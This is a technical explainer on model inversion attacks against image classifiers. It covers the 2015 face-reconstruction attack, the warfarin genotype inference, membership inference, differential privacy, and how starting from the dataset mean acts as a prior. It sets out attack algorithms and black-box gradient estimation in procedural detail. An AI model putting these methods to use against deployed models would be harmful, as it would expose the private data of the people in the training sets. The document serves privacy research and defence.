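# Model inversion of trained classifiers and the use of the dataset mean as a starting point

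## What model inversion recovers and what the attacker brings to it

Model inversion uses a trained machine-learning model to synthesise inputs that reveal what its training data looked like. The model is most often an image classifier. The attacker picks a class, starts from some image, and gradually changes the pixels to raise the classifier's score for that class. If each class is one employee of a company, the finished image may resemble that employee, even though the attacker has never seen the employee's photographs. Security researchers took up the idea in the mid-2010s, most visibly in a 2015 attack on a small face-recognition model. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use almost the same procedure, which they call activation maximisation or feature visualisation.

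The recovered image depends on the classifier and on choices the attacker made before using it, including the image from which the search begins. Some researchers begin from the dataset mean, the pixel-by-pixel average of all the training inputs. The average of many centred portraits is already a blurred face, so this choice is not neutral, because it gives the attacker a face before the classifier has had any effect.

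### From pixels to scores and back

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, one for each pixel in each of three colours. A classifier is a function that turns this list into one number per class, called the class scores or logits. S_c(x) denotes the score of class c on image x. In the simplest classifier, a linear one, S_c(x) = w_c · x + b_c, which is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A deep network also produces one score per class, but computes it through many layers of arithmetic.

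A further step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to one, so a class can gain probability because its own score rises or because the other scores fall.

The gradient of S_c with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the score changes when only that value changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is w_c for every image. For a deep network, it varies from image to image and is a good guide only to the effect of small changes. Software computes it by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, but inversion adjusts the image instead of the weights.

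The basic attack needs nothing more:

1. Choose a target class c and a starting point, written x0.
2. Compute the gradient of S_c at the current image x.
3. Replace x with x + η∇S_c(x), where ∇S_c(x) is that gradient and η is a small step size.
4. Clip every pixel to the valid range, for instance 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop once the score passes a threshold or the steps run out.

Researchers disagree about whether to maximise the class score S_c or the softmax probability P_c. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the score, because a search can raise P_c merely by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried maximising P_c and got less distinct images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely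 to produce a high score for "impala" too, since the two antelopes look alike. Maximising P_c or its logarithm favours features that distinguish the class from others. However, the gradient of log P_c is ∇S_c − Σ_j P_j∇S_j, which approaches zero as P_c approaches one, so the search can stall once the classifier becomes confident.

### Class representatives, training samples and membership

The basic attack produces a class representative, a synthesised input that the classifier scores as typical of a class. It need not match any training example. In *Inceptionism*, a Google Research post, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used a network to generate images of dumbbells, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network had perhaps never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, the images revealed something about the training set as a whole, but nothing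 about any particular photograph in it.

Training-sample reconstruction tries to recover individual training examples. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) cites Balle and colleagues, who trained a second network to recover one data record from a model. They make the very strong assumption that the attacker already has every other record in the training set, but the output is a specific person's record.

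In membership inference, the attacker already has a complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training set, so the attack recovers no image. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this with Texas hospital discharge records and answered correctly more than 70% of the time. When a model concerns a single disease, confirming that a person's record was in the training set can reveal their diagnosis. Differential privacy limits these attacks by design, because it guarantees a bound on how far one person's record can shift the output.

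The literature does not always distinguish these goals. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) describes inversion as an attempt to reconstruct the original training data. NIST holds that inversion yields images similar in meaning to the training images but cannot directly reconstruct them. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) makes one exception, for a class with a single training sample.

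Shokri and colleagues go further and describe the result as an average of the features that characterise a class. On their account, the face attack worked because each class was one person, so an average of the class was still recognisable as that person. To test more varied classes, they inverted a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. None of the ten images was recognisable, though the best, the truck, vaguely resembled the average truck picture. The experiment is good evidence that a varied class gives a poor picture, but weaker evidence that inversion computes an average. Nothing in the five steps above steers a deep network's search towards the class mean, and nine of the ten images did not look like an average.

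### What the attacker can see of the model

Step 2 requires white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interfaces that return a confidence score for every class from those that return only the predicted label.

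The attack is harder without access to the gradient, but still possible. An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the scores change, which takes more than 12,000 queries per step for a 64 by 64 colour image. Random search is a cruder method, and Shokri and colleagues used a version of it to make synthetic records. They started with a random record, altered it, and accepted the new version if the model's confidence in the target class had not dropped.

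NIST instead defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data as well as the parameters, and classes an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as grey-box. Papers on inversion mostly call the second attacker white-box, which is reasonable because an attacker with the training data would have nothing left to recover. The dataset mean falls between the two definitions because it is a statistic of the private data. An attacker who starts from it has used more than the parameters, even if the paper describes the attack only as "white-box".

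Greater access to the model also does not guarantee a better reconstruction. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* reports that black-box attacks that use generative networks can outperform their white-box equivalents. Knowing what faces look like can help the attacker more than having access to the gradient.

### Why a high score usually looks like noise

An image made of 12,288 random pixel values looks like static and practically never like a face. Real images lie near a small, thin region of the space of possible images, called the data manifold, and a point away from it is off-manifold. In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the manifold as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Changes such as a turned head or a dimmer lamp move an image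 along this surface, but added speckle moves it off.

Training fits the classifier's scores to examples on or near this surface and leaves them largely unconstrained elsewhere. The space elsewhere is enormous, and small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in a score. Suppose the gradient entries of a class score for a 224 by 224 colour image have an average size of 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, a change nobody would notice, increases it by about 5.9 as long as the gradient holds steady. If the other scores stay the same, the odds of the class go up more than 350-fold.

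Peng and colleagues measured how much of a gradient lies along the surface. They took two networks trained on 64 by 64 pictures of celebrities and estimated the surface's directions with a separate network that compresses an image to 256 numbers. Their alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto the surface. It is 1 for a gradient that lies wholly along the surface and 0 for one at right angles to it. The two networks scored about 0.15 and 0.18, while a random direction would score about √(256/12,288), or 0.14. This means that only 2 or 3% of the gradient's squared length points towards other realistic images, against 2% for a random direction. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the compressing network only approximates the true surface. Peng and colleagues also tracked the score through whole inversions, using a generator to define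 the surface, and found that it stayed low while the classifier's confidence rose.

The basic attack tends to end in noise when it starts from random pixels. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a well-known network classifies as "bell pepper" but that looks to a person like a fine-grained coloured pattern. A similar search that starts from a photograph of a school bus can end in a picture that still looks like a school bus but that the network labels "ostrich". The two results differ mainly in the starting point, x0. Both are adversarial examples in the broad sense, because the model confidently assigns each a class that it doesn't resemble to a person. Many authors, including NIST, use the term only for altered copies of real inputs.

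A model's confidence does not help distinguish good inversions from bad ones. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies attacks on models made to forget part of their data. It reports that the highest class probabilities a model gave to inverted samples closely matched the distribution for real samples, although people could not recognise the inverted samples.

### Where prior knowledge enters

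To get something recognisable, the attacker has to add a prior, meaning anything known or assumed about the data before consulting the model. Probability theory shows where it belongs. By Bayes' rule, the direction in which an image becomes more plausible as a member of class c is a sum of two gradients:

∇log p(x | c) = ∇log p(c | x) + ∇log p(x)

An ordinary classifier supplies the first term but not the second, which measures how plausible x is as an image of any kind. The basic attack sets the second term to zero, which is equivalent to assuming that random static is as likely as a portrait within the allowed range. Zhou and colleagues define model inversion as taking two inputs, the trained model and the attacker's prior knowledge. They treat an attack with no prior knowledge as a limiting case and note that the attackers in the pioneering studies typically had some, even if only the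 identity of the target.

A prior can enter at five places.

- The starting point. Random noise carries almost no information about the data, and the dataset mean carries a good deal. Simonyan and colleagues began from an all-zero image, which sounds like no information at all, but their network took images with the mean already subtracted, and they added the mean back at the end.
- A penalty term. The attacker subtracts from the score a quantity that is large for unnatural images, such as those with extreme pixel values or abrupt jumps between neighbours. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect.
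- The allowed range. Clipping assumes that the attacker knows the input format and the values each entry can take.
- A generator, a network trained on public images that turns a short code into a realistic picture. The attacker searches over codes, so every candidate is at least roughly a face.
- The stopping time. Few steps leave the result close to x0. An attacker who stops when the picture looks right has also used his own idea of what it should look like.

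Attacks on deep image classifiers now rely mostly on a generator. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes the move from optimising pixels directly to searching only among a generator's outputs. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of a class-confidence term and a realism term.

The starting point and the stopping time appear in no such formula, but they matter because the search is local and short. How much they matter is partly an empirical question, and the evidence in Nguyen and colleagues is mixed. Searches from different random images often converge on similar results. Starting from an average of real training images, however, gave more coherent pictures, with one whole object where other methods scattered fragments, and starting from averages of different groups of training images has produced different versions of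 the same class. Some attacks also use the target classifier to choose the starting point. *Confidently Wrong* describes a widely used attack that samples random codes and, before any gradient step, keeps those to which the classifier gives the highest confidence.

To test which parts of a recovered image came from the model, we can change the model while keeping the attacker's choices fixed, or change the starting point while keeping the model fixed, and see what changes in the image. A high class score or a realistic face is not enough evidence, because noise can also score highly and the realism may come from the attacker's generator or mean image.

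## Faces recovered from a small recognition model

Model inversion got its name from an attack on medical data. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, a patient needs. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The model was a linear regression, a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics, fitted to the records of 2,644 patients. The researchers asked whether someone who knew a patient's dose and background could use the model in reverse to infer the patient's versions of those genes.

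### Guessing a gene from a dose

The attacker in this study has the model, the patient's stable dose y, and some facts such as age, race, height and weight. He also knows how large the model's errors usually are and how common each value of each characteristic is in the data. These frequencies are the marginals, and medical studies often publish them. The attack then goes through every possible variant of the gene:

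1. Complete the patient's record with that variant, and with every possible combination of the other unknown characteristics.
2. Run each completed record x′ through the model to get a predicted dose f(x′).
3. Give the record the weight π(y, f(x′)) · Π_i p_i(x′_i), where π is the probability that the true dose is y when the model predicts f(x′), and p_i is the marginal of characteristic i.
4. Add up the weights for each variant and return the variant with the largest total.

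Suppose 40% of patients have one variant and 30% have another, but the patient's dose is three times as likely under the rarer one. The weights are then in the ratio 0.4 to 0.9, so the attacker guesses the rarer variant. The product of marginals is an explicit prior that treats the characteristics as independent, the assumption that adds the least information when the attacker knows only how common each value is.

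Always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant is correct for 36% of patients. The attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate, and came within about 5 points of a model trained directly to predict the variant. For CYP2C9, guessing the most common variant is correct for 75% of patients, and neither the attack nor the directly trained model was more accurate.

For VKORC1, the attack was only 3 points more accurate on patients in the training data than on 853 others, so most of its success would carry over to patients outside the training data. Shokri and colleagues argue that the attack need not be a privacy breach, since the link between gene and dose is a scientific fact about all patients. This is convincing for most of the gain, but a small gap in favour of training patients persisted over 100 repeats of the split.

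Fredrikson and colleagues also tested differential privacy as a defence. With strong privacy settings, the attack on the regression model did no better on training patients than on others. But in simulated clinical trials, the added noise made the recommended doses worse, and the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times that of current practice.

### The 2015 algorithm

Trying every value is possible for a gene with three variants but not for a photograph. Even if each of 10,304 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2^10,304 candidates. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the enumeration with gradient descent. Their attacker knows a person's name, which is one of the model's class labels, and wants the person's face. The search minimises a cost:

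c(x) = 1 − f̃_label(x) + AuxTerm(x)

Here f̃_label(x) is the probability that the model assigns to the named person, written P_c in the previous section. AuxTerm represents anything else the attacker knows about the image. A variant of the attack that starts with a blurred photograph of the victim uses this term. For reconstruction from a name alone, the researchers set it to zero, so the cost function is 0 when the model assigns the person a probability of 1, and 1 when it assigns a probability of 0.

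The MI-Face algorithm takes the label and four settings. The experiments set a maximum of α = 5,000 steps, a patience of β = 100 steps, a threshold of γ = 0.99 and a step size of λ = 0.1.

1. Define the cost c for the chosen label.
2. Set the starting point x0 to 0.
3. Compute x_i = Process(x_{i−1} − λ∇c(x_{i−1})), where Process is an optional clean-up of the image.
4. Stop if c(x_i) is no lower than the highest of the previous β costs.
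5. Stop if c(x_i) ≤ γ.
6. Otherwise return to step 3, up to α times. At the end, output the image with the lowest cost, together with that cost.

In step 5, the pseudocode stops when the cost is at most γ, but the accompanying text uses at least γ, and neither rule works with γ = 0.99. A model that is undecided between 40 people gives each a probability of 0.025, so the cost starts near 0.975 and the pseudocode would stop after one step. The researchers presumably meant to stop once the probability reached 0.99, but anyone repeating the attack has to choose a rule.

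The 2015 attack starts from an image of zeros, which is a black rectangle because pixel values run from 0 to 1. Unlike the zero image of Simonyan and colleagues, it does not represent the dataset mean, so the attacker does not start with a face. Later versions of the attack don't always start from zeros. *ML-Doctor* (2021), a comparison of several privacy attacks, describes the 2015 method as starting from a noise sample.

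Process did nothing for two of the three target models. The third contained autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and expand it again. For this model, the attacker searched over codes instead of pixels. At each step, Process expanded the code into an image, applied a denoising filter and then a sharpening filter, and compressed the result again. This removed much of the image's noise and brought its brightness closer to that of the training photographs.

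Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, and Zhou and colleagues both describe these filters as the prior of the 2015 attack, but this is accurate only for the autoencoder model. The filters encode the attacker's belief that photographs are smooth with crisp edges, but the part of the network that expands codes into images was trained on the private faces. If the search in that model began from a code of zeros, the first image might not have been black, because it would depend on constants fitted to those faces during training.

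### Forty people and three models

The faces came from the AT&T Laboratories Cambridge database, which has ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people. Lighting and expression vary, and some people appear both with and without glasses. Fredrikson and colleagues trained on seven photographs of each person (280 in total) and kept three for validation (120 in total). The error rates below correspond to nine, five and four mistakes on the validation photographs.

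| Target model | Hidden layers | Error | Average attack time | Average steps | Recovered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | None | 7.5% | 1.4 seconds | 5.6 | Sharp, recognisable features |
| Multilayer perceptron | One, with 3,000 units | 4.2% | 22 minutes | 3,096 | Faint outline of the features |
| Stacked denoising autoencoder | Two, with 1,000 and 300 units | 3.3% | 12 minutes | 4,729 | Considerably blurrier |

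The softmax model was the least accurate classifier but gave the best faces, while the most accurate classifier gave the blurriest. The attack on the softmax model also used the least prior knowledge, because it started from a black image and used no auxiliary term or filters. Whatever identified the person in those images must therefore have come from the model.

To measure how recognisable the recovered faces were, the researchers ran the attack on all 40 people and hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a recovered image and five photographs, and either picked the matching person or answered that none matched. The targeted person was among the five in 80% of the tasks. In another 10%, an ordinary photograph replaced the recovered image, as a baseline for how well workers could match faces. Three workers did each task, for 8 cents plus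 a 5-cent bonus for a correct answer.

With the softmax model, workers gave the right answer 75% of the time overall, and picked out the targeted person in up to 87% of the cases where that person was present. They did worse with the other two models, but still at least twice as well as random guessing among six answers. Fredrikson and colleagues also report nearly 95% for skilled workers, meaning those who completed at least five tasks with at least 75% accuracy. This definition seems to select workers partly for having answered correctly, so the figures for all workers are more reliable.

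A line-up of five people is also an easy test. Glasses, a beard or the shape of the hair may be enough to identify the right person, so a correct choice shows that the image contains identifying features, but not that it closely resembles the person. The study did not compare the recovered images with an average of each person's photographs. That comparison would have shown how much of the photographs' information the attack recovers.

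The researchers also tried the attack without access to the gradient, estimating it from the model's reported probabilities, which takes about 20,000 queries per step. This worked well on the softmax model and took about a minute, but they estimated that recovering a single face from either of the other two models would take 50 to 80 days. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest 0.05 made the softmax faces unrecognisable, and rounding to 0.1 left no image, because rounding hides the effect of a tiny change to one pixel. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the rounding, for instance by making larger changes.

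### Why the pose has to stay the same

In *Robust or Private?*, Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) report that the attack works on the AT&T faces only for people whose pose and position do not vary between photographs. They illustrate this with one class that was recovered well and one that was not. This is thin evidence, but there is good reason to expect the pattern.

If the head is in the same place in all seven of a person's training photographs, their class mean is a slightly soft portrait of that person. Each photograph is the sum of what all seven share and what is particular to it, such as a smile or a shadow. Averaging preserves the shared part, which here includes the eyes, hairline and jaw. If the particular parts are independent, averaging also shrinks their typical size by a factor of √7, to about 38%.

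Head movement between photographs blurs the class mean. Suppose an eye has brightness 0.2 and the skin around it 0.7, a difference of 0.5. If the eye falls on the same pixels in all seven photographs, the mean keeps the full difference. If it falls on different pixels each time, each spot is dark in only one photograph, so the difference drops to about 0.07 and the mean shows seven faint smudges instead of one eye. The mean of a class such as "truck" is blurrier still, because the trucks themselves differ as well as their positions.

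Inversion favours whatever separates the person from the other 39 rather than computing this mean, so it can exaggerate unusual features and leave out common ones. But softmax regression has just one weight per pixel for each person, so it can't adjust for changes in an eye's position. It depends on features staying in place for much the same reason that the mean does.

The attack can fail even when the images within a class are similar. In *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks*, Basu, Izmailov and Mesterharm (2019) searched pixel by pixel for handwritten digits in a two-layer network. Images of one digit are fairly alike, yet the search returned unrecognisable patterns, and a similar experiment on clothing produced noise that the classifier labelled with high confidence. Yang and colleagues also got poor faces when they ran the 2015 attack on a more complex recognition network.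 Zhou and colleagues attribute such failures to adversarial examples. The CIFAR-10 network that Shokri and colleagues inverted had both problems, because its classes were varied and the model was deep.

Opinions differ on how well the attack works even on small networks. Jia's *The Secret Revealer*, which introduces an attack that uses a generator, calls earlier results on simple neural networks unconvincing. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*. They trained a network with 3,000 hidden units on the AT&T faces, as in 2015, and inverted it at different stages of training. The recovered face grew more like the training photographs as training went on, but the attack already worked well after a few passes over the data. They conclude that the attack needs a model that generalises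 well enough, which suggests that the face comes from what the network uses to recognise the person and not from memorised photographs.

### Whether an average exposes anyone

Shokri and colleagues object that inversion recovers no specific photograph and cannot tell whether a given photograph was in the training set. They argue that an attacker who applied the face method to the warfarin model would get an average of many patients' genomes, which would not be any real person's genome. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) adds that when a class is one person, the result resembles any image of that person, whether or not the model trained on it. The recognition study fits this description, because workers matched the recovered faces to photographs of the targeted person that came from the validation set.

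The attack therefore recovers a class representative. Zhou and colleagues classify it that way, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists it among attacks that recover individual samples. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker can recover a representative identity without preserving all the differences within the class.

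None of this settles whether the person in the picture has lost any privacy. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) describes an attacker who recovers the likeness of a victim, Alice, much as a police artist draws a suspect from a witness's memory. It concedes that some readers will see no violation, because the image is not her exact face. But if Alice wears glasses or has brown hair, the attacker learns this, which in some contexts is already a breach of privacy.

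One side wants to protect individual photographs, and the other wants to protect the person in them. If we delete one of Alice's seven photographs and retrain, the model barely changes and the attack still produces her face. If we delete all seven, the model has no class for Alice, so the attack has no class to target. In the warfarin case, however, the attack on a patient is almost as accurate after we delete everything about that patient. The argument that inversion reveals only facts about the population is therefore strong for warfarin but weak for faces. An average of Alice's photographs is information about her, and the attacker could get it from the model only because her photographs were in the training data.

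A less famous experiment by Fredrikson and colleagues in 2015 also counts against dismissing model inversion in general. They attacked decision trees, which classify a record through a series of questions. The trees were trained on surveys that asked about infidelity and pornography. The attacker knew a respondent's other answers, how common each answer was overall, and how many training records had followed each path through the tree. On the published trees, every "yes" the attacker inferred was correct, but he found only 21% of the people who had admitted infidelity and under 1% of those who had watched pornography. When the researchers trained their own trees on half of the infidelity survey, the attack was on average 593 times as precise for people in that half as for the rest, a gap that a fact about the whole population could not produce.

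A defence has to do more to protect a person than to protect a single photograph. Differential privacy sets a limit of a factor of e^ε for one record, where ε is a parameter the defender chooses. If each photograph counts as a record and ε is 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one photograph but e^7, or about 1,100, for all seven photographs of Alice. For this reason, *Deep Models Under the GAN* argues that protecting individual records is not enough when an attacker wants a likeness. To cover Alice herself, a guarantee has to treat all her photographs as a single record.

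## A linear classifier inverted by hand from the data mean

The softmax regression model gave the sharpest faces in the 2015 attack and is simple enough to invert by hand. Doing so shows how the starting point acts as a prior and how much of the finished image comes from it. The derivation uses idealised data and numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and it applies only partly to deep networks.

### Nine directions out of 784

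MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has ten classes and images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. For a linear classifier with weight vectors w_j, the earlier formula for the gradient of log P_c becomes

∇log P_c = w_c − Σ_j P_j w_j = Σ_j P_j (w_c − w_j)

The term for j = c is zero, so every step is a mixture of nine fixed patterns, each of which is the target's weights minus the weights of one other class. Only their proportions vary during the search. Every pixel can change, but the image as a whole can move in at most nine independent directions. Without clipping, the finished image matches x0 in the 775 directions perpendicular to these. Clipping can change the image in those directions too, because it alters pixels individually.

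If x0 is random noise with the same variance in every pixel, about 98.9% (775/784) of its squared length lies in directions that the search can't reach. If x0 is the average digit, the finished image keeps the average digit's values in those directions. Two attackers with the same model can therefore end up with very different pictures, with most of the difference coming from x0. In the AT&T face model, with 40 people and 10,304 pixels, the search could move in at most 39 directions. Apart from the effects of clipping, the image stayed at zero in the other 10,265, as in the black rectangle it started from.

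An attacker who maximises the score S_c instead moves along w_c alone. This direction depends on a convention, because adding the same vector to the weights of all ten classes changes w_c but none of the probabilities. The natural choice is to have the ten weight vectors sum to zero. Training keeps their sum at zero if they all start at zero, because the changes to them cancel out at every step. With this choice, w_c is itself a mixture of the nine patterns.

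### Stopping early as a Gaussian prior

Suppose the attacker maximises S_c from the dataset mean μ, taking n steps of size η. The result is x = μ + t w_c, where t = nη is the total step. Now suppose a second attacker has no stopping rule, but subtracts a penalty for distance from the mean and maximises

w_c · x − |x − μ|²/(2t)

The gradient of this expression is w_c − (x − μ)/t, which is zero at x = μ + t w_c, so both attackers get the same image. Apart from a constant, the penalty is the log density of a Gaussian with mean μ and variance t for every pixel, and it takes the place of log p(x) in Bayes' rule. An attacker who takes 40 steps of size 0.001 is in effect assuming that pixel values have a standard deviation of √0.04 = 0.2 around the mean. Doubling the number of steps raises the standard deviation to 0.28.

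Starting from noise also implies a prior, but one centred on that particular noise image, which is hard to defend as a belief about digits. Some attacks explicitly limit the distance from the starting point. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, drew starting points from a Gaussian fitted to each class and kept the search within a fixed distance of them. For a linear score, such a limit and early stopping both give points on the same straight path.

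Statisticians know this equivalence from model fitting, where the search changes weights instead of pixels. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) describes a 1995 result by Bishop that early stopping and a penalty on large weights lead to similar solutions in linear regression. It adds that the same holds when the search starts from a nonzero point and the penalty is on distance from that point.

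The match is exact for a linear score but only approximate for a curved one. Suppose the objective has a peak, with curvature λ in some direction. With very small steps, a search that stops at t covers 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to the peak, while the penalized solution lies λt/(1 + λt) of the way there. For λt = 0.1 these are 9.5% and 9.1%, but for λt = 1 they are 63% and 50%. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) restores an exact match by letting the penalty's strength differ between directions. The loss from using a single strength is still modest, since *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) proves that the expected error of the best-stopped search is at most 1.2147 times that of the best-tuned penalty. Treating an early stop as a Gaussian prior is therefore a reasonable approximation when the score curves gently.

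### When the search passes through the class mean

Suppose the images of each class scatter around their class mean μ_c with the same variance σ² in every direction, and all classes are equally common. The best classifier then has weights w_c = (μ_c − μ)/σ², which sum to zero over the classes. The search from the mean follows

x = μ + (t/σ²)(μ_c − μ)

The search follows a straight line from the dataset mean to the class mean. It reaches the class mean at t = σ² and then overshoots, because a linear score has no maximum. If a pixel averages 0.5 over all the data and 0.7 in the target class, it reaches 0.7 at t = σ² and 0.9 at t = 2σ². The resulting image exaggerates whatever distinguishes the class. Because the score rises at a constant rate, it can't be used to decide when to stop.

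At t = σ², the image is the sum of μ, which the attacker supplied, and μ_c − μ, which came from the model. The same search from a black image gives only μ_c − μ, the class's difference from the average. Starting from noise gives that difference plus the noise. The attacker could not have extracted the whole mean from the model. The weights contain only differences between means, and the constants b_c affect the probabilities only through their nine differences, so the constants provide at most nine numbers about the mean's 784.

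Real linear classifiers can come close to this ideal. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) studied classifiers trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST and found that the weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7. With a very strong penalty on large weights, a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with as wide a gap as possible, converged to the direction between the two class means. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) explain that equal noise in all directions favours this result because it has no structure for the weights to cancel, and the smallest weight vector that gives the right output points along the signal.

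### Two variances

Real images vary far more in some directions than others. Suppose an image has two values, and the class means are (1, 0.05) and (−1, −0.05). Within each class, the first value has a variance of 1 and the second 0.01, so their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. The data fill a thin horizontal strip, which roughly represents the data manifold, and the dataset mean is (0, 0).

The best classifier divides each coordinate of the class mean by its variance, so the weights are w = (1, 5) for the first class and (−1, −5) for the second. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−2w · x)). The second value raises accuracy only from 84.1% to 86.8%, but it gets five times the weight of the first because it varies so little that a shift of 0.05 is half a standard deviation. As a result, the gradient points 76 degrees away from the class mean.

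The table shows two searches that start from the dataset mean. One uses the plain gradient, and the other multiplies the gradient by the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each value varies and how the values vary together.

| Total step t | Point with plain gradient | Probability | Point with gradient times Σ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.627 | (0.01, 0.0005) | 0.506 |
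| 0.05 | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.931 | (0.05, 0.0025) | 0.531 |
| 1 | (1, 5) | above 0.999 | (1, 0.05) | 0.924 |

At t = 0.05, the plain search has reached (0.05, 0.25), where the probability is 0.931, compared with 0.924 at the class mean. An attacker who judged by confidence would therefore prefer this point. But it is 2.5 standard deviations from the middle of the strip, and real members of the class are about 12 times as dense at the class mean as they are here. The first value, in which the classes mainly differ, has covered only a twentieth of its distance. Starting in the middle of the data did not prevent the error, and stopping early only limits its size.

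Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who took large classifier weights as a guide to brain function could cut in the wrong place. In their example, the classes differ only in the first of two measurement channels, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Noise in the two channels is correlated, so the second channel helps cancel noise in the first. Using both channels raises the correlation between the model's output and the true class from 0.83 to 0.92.

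Kindermans and colleagues show that changing the direction of such noise rotates the weights even though the signal stays the same. They conclude that the part of the input that carries the signal cannot be identified from the weights alone. They also examined every neuron in VGG16, a deep image classifier, and found that for each one, a direction learned from data captured more of the relevant information in the input than the neuron's own weights did. This suggests that deep networks have the same problem, though it doesn't test inversion directly.

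Multiplying the weights by the covariance solves the problem in the linear case. In the two-value example, Σw = (1 × 1, 0.01 × 5) = (1, 0.05), which is the class mean. In the example of Haufe and colleagues, the same multiplication turns weights in the ratio (1, 2) into the correct direction (1, 0). They prove that, for a linear model with one output, this product shows how strongly each input channel reflects the output. The corrected search corresponds to a Gaussian prior with penalty (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)/(2t). This prior has the elongated shape of the data, while the plain search assumes equal scatter in all directions.

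The correction requires far more prior knowledge than the mean does. For 784 pixels, the mean is 784 numbers and the covariance is 307,720. An attacker can estimate both from public images, but may present the correction as merely a better way to run the search. *Feature Visualization* (2017) recommends a similar change of coordinates, called preconditioning. It suggests, as a first choice, coordinates in which the data are uncorrelated and vary equally. A gradient step in those coordinates is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by Σ. For images, the article uses waves of different frequencies, rescaled to have equal energy, and measures the correlations between colours in the training set. It notes that preconditioning doesn't move the optima, but a linear score has no optima, so the choice of coordinates determines where the search goes.

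Peng and colleagues show that when a generator produces the image, a small gradient step in the generator's code moves the image by JJᵀ times the gradient, where J records how each entry of the code changes the image. JJᵀ plays the role of Σ, but it varies from image to image. Multiplying by it helps because the raw gradient is hardly better aligned with the generator's images than a random direction.

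A classifier can be accurate even when its gradient points the wrong way. Tanay and Griffin calculated the effect of tilting a classifier's boundary towards a direction in which the data barely vary. If the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the classifications. They distinguish tilting that improves accuracy, as in the two-value example, from tilting that only fits chance patterns in the training data. A stronger penalty on large weights can remove the second kind without reducing accuracy, but removing the first kind makes the classifier worse.

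### A mean with no data around it

In the examples so far, the mean lies among the data. Now suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with one class on the upper half and the other on the lower half. The dataset mean is the centre of the circle, 1 away from every data point. The mean of the upper class is also inside the circle, 2/π (about 0.64) above the centre. A search for this class starts at the centre, moves up through the class mean, crosses the circle at a single point and continues outside it.

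Multiplying by the covariance doesn't help, because the variance is one half in every direction, so it only changes the speed. A Gaussian prior centered at the mean gives the highest density to a place where there are no data. To do better, the attacker needs to know that the data lie on a circle, which can't be determined from the mean and covariance.

Tanay and Griffin built an artificial set of 100 by 100 pixel images to show that a linear classifier can be free of adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained classifier ignored the left half and gave the whole right half nearly equal weight. The dataset mean is grey all over, so a search for the white class that started there would turn the right half white and leave the left half grey. The result would be recognisable because the inversion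 recovers what distinguishes the class, but its plain grey left half is an average that never occurs in the data.

The mean of a set of portraits can also look unlike any portrait in the set. If half the heads face left and half face right, the mean shows both views superimposed.

### From one layer to many

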